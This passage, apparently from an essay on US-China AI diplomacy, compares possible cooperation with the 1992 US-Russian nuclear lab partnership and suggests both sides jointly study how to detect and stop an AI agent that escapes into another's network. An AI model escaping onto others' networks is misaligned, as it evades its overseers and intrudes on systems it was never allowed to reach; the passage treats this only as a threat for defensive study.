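American and Chinese AI experts would start from a less favourable position than the Russians and Americans of 1992. Neither country needs the other's money, and each regards AI as a contest it could win. The Russian and American laboratories also shared a danger they could see and measure, which was badly guarded uranium and plutonium. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably an agent that escapes into somebody else's network, because experts from both countries could use a test network to study how to detect and stop one without either side opening its nuclear systems to the other.
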